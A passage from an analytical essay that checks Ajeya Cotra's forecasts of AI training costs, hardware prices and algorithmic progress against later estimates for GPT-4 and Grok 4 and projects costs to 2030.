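The high estimate for GPT-3 is Lyzhov's. The low estimate, just under $2 million, is a rough calculation from the cost study, which puts the hardware cost of developing GPT-3, including experiments, at $4 million and that of GPT-4 at $90 million. GPT-4's final training run accounted for about 44% of its total, and the calculation assumes the same share for GPT-3. The figure for Gemini Ultra is less certain than GPT-4's because Google doesn't sell its chips, so the study had to estimate what they cost to make.

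Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips for Grok 4. It calculated the cost of these hours in two ways, from a rental rate of about $2 an hour and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. The agreement supports the price per hour, but both methods rely on the same estimate of hours used, which comes from vague public statements by xAI.

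No run since Grok 4 is known to have cost much more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost in Epoch AI's database rose roughly tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026, to about the level Grok 4 had already reached. However, the database covers only some models, and laboratories rarely publish what they spend. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10^26 operations also suggests that later runs have not cost much more. At Grok 4's cost per operation, such a run would cost less than $100 million.

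The cost study found that training costs for frontier models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. It covered 41 models, each among the ten largest when released. Leaving out models trained on Google's chips raises the rate to about 2.9x. If costs grew 2.4x a year from GPT-4's, the first $1 billion training run would come around the start of 2027.

Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for growth in training cost is higher, at 3.5x a year. It fits Epoch AI's other two trends, because multiplying it by the 1.49x annual growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2x, close to the 5x annual growth in training compute. But the cost of the most expensive training run has risen more slowly. After inflation, Grok 4 cost about 12 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the record rose about 2.9x a year. If the record then stayed near that level until July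 2026, average growth since GPT-4 falls to about 2x a year.

### The forecasts for 2025

In August 2022 Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report, because a market downturn had hit technology companies hard. Her correction to FLOP per dollar in the same update had a much larger effect, in the opposite direction.

Others became more optimistic. The cost study quotes Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, as claiming in April 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. OpenAI, at least, doesn't seem to have spent that much on one run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that all the final runs behind OpenAI's released models together cost about $500 million in 2024.

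The table compares the forecasts with Grok 4, whose cost is about $400 million in 2020 dollars.

| | Cost of the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra in 2020, for 2025 | $1 billion | 4.0 x 10^17 | 4.0 x 10^26 |
| Cotra with her 2022 hardware estimate, for 2025 | $1 billion | 3.8 x 10^18 | 3.8 x 10^27 |
| Median superforecaster, for 2024 | $35 million | 7 x 10^17 | 2.5 x 10^25 |
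| Grok 4, 2025 | $400 million | 1.3 x 10^18 | 5 x 10^26 |

Cotra's original forecast of cost was too high by a factor of 2.5, and her forecast of FLOP per dollar was too low by a factor of about 3. These errors nearly cancel, so the implied training compute is within about 25% of the estimate for Grok 4. Her forecasts also implied that training compute would double every 5.0 months up to 2025, which is close to the 5.2 months Epoch AI has measured since 2020.

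With Cotra's 2022 hardware estimate and the same $1 billion, the model overestimates the training compute of xAI's run almost eightfold. The 2022 estimate of FLOP per dollar is about three times what xAI seems to have got, while the original estimate was too low by a similar factor. At least for this run, the correction improved neither the hardware forecast nor the training compute forecast.

The estimates for Grok 4 aren't fully consistent. To perform 5 x 10^26 FLOP in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have had to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, well above the 40% or so that other large runs have achieved. At 40%, the run would have used 3.5 x 10^26 FLOP. This is still within 15% of Cotra's original forecast, so the match doesn't depend on which estimate is right.

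Her earlier milestones, $20 million by the end of 2020 and $80 million by the end of 2021, were less accurate. GPT-3 cost at most $12 million, and GPT-4 cost about $40 million in 2022, or perhaps $80 million at rental prices. Unless companies kept much larger runs secret, spending was one to two years behind her forecast in the early 2020s and then partly caught up.

### Money for a larger run

Training runs may have fallen short of $1 billion for reasons other than a lack of money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace, a $1 billion run would take about 2.5% of a year's spending.

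Some of that money pays for serving customers, but research budgets also go mostly to other things. Denain and Wu compared three companies:

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

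The rest went to experiments, training data generation, and models that the companies never released. These ratios are mostly near the top of the range of 2 to 10 that Cotra assumed for a whole project, and they don't include salaries. They are only a loose test of that assumption, because they cover all of a company's research in a year rather than a single project. For GPT-4 alone, the cost study's figures imply a total cost, including staff, of 3.5 to 5 times that of the final run.

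If the ratio of a company's budget to the cost of its training run stays near 10, a company would need a budget of $1 trillion for the $100 billion run that Cotra forecast for 2040. But company budgets are growing much faster than she assumed.

### Whether algorithmic progress was the main error

In 2023 Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, published an extended version of her model that allowed AI to speed up its own development. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander used the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* to conclude that Cotra and Davidson had estimated spending and prices closely but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress.

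The comparison uses effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. According to Alexander, physical computation grew 3.6x a year and algorithms improved 3.0x, for a total of 10.7x. Cotra and Davidson had expected a total of 3.6x, with algorithms improving 1.3x, which leaves about 2.8x for physical computation. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 77% of the error. The gap is larger in Crox's own totals, with effective compute growing about 12x a year, compared with 2.5x in Davidson's original model.

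With Crox's changes, Davidson's model forecasts that AI will automate the whole economy in about 2030 instead of 2040. Alexander attributes this shift to Epoch AI's data, but faster growth alone moves the date only to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a judgement about how much research AI could already automate in 2024, which cut the estimated computation for full automation from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective FLOP.

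The cost data supports Alexander's ranking of the errors for the years up to 2025. If algorithms improved 3.0x a year instead of 1.3x, five years of progress made computation about 65 times more effective than Cotra expected. Her errors in spending and hardware prices were each a factor of 3 or less, and they were in opposite directions. "Close" is a fair description of the two inputs together, but a generous one of the spending forecast alone, since costs rose roughly 3x a year from her starting point and she had expected 4x.

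The error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came partly from her evidence and partly from her adjustment to it. Her main source, Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7x a year. She then assumed slower progress because she thought a transformative model would be harder to optimise for than a single benchmark. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3x and 3.0x, and the measured rate accounts for the other 70%. Alexander says the measured rate was low because matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, and that later research found algorithmic progress to vary by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task.

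Alexander also lists the length of training runs as a separate factor that Cotra and Davidson ignored. This fits his definition of spending as money for chips and data centres. But in Cotra's model, spending means the cost of one run, and a run that lasts twice as long on the same chips costs twice as much. Her forecast therefore already included longer runs, though she didn't model them separately.

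After 2025, the spending forecast could become the larger source of error. Cotra expected spending growth to slow abruptly, from 4x a year to about 1.4x. The table projects spending to the start of 2030 at several growth rates, in 2020 dollars. Cotra's projection starts from $1 billion at the start of 2025, and the others start from the cost of Grok 4.

| Growth in cost per year | Source of the rate | Largest run at the start of 2030 |
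|---|---|---|
| 1.36x | Cotra's forecast | $4.6 billion |
| 2.0x | Record cost, GPT-4 to July 2026 | $9 billion |
| 2.4x | Frontier models, 2016 to 2023 | $21 billion |
| 3.5x | Epoch AI, November 2026 | $110 billion |

Even the slowest measured rate gives about twice Cotra's figure, despite the lower starting point. If spending grew 3.5x a year, the $100 billion training run that she expected in 2040 would come a decade early, and the ratio of spending to her forecast would grow by a factor of 2.6 each year. For algorithms, the corresponding ratio would grow by a factor of 2.3 each year.

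The fastest rate of growth in training compute will be hard to sustain. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. It expected training runs for frontier models to reach that length around 2027. Unless developers compensate by using more chips, compute would then grow about 2.9x a year instead of 5x, and costs would grow about 2x a year instead of 3.5x.
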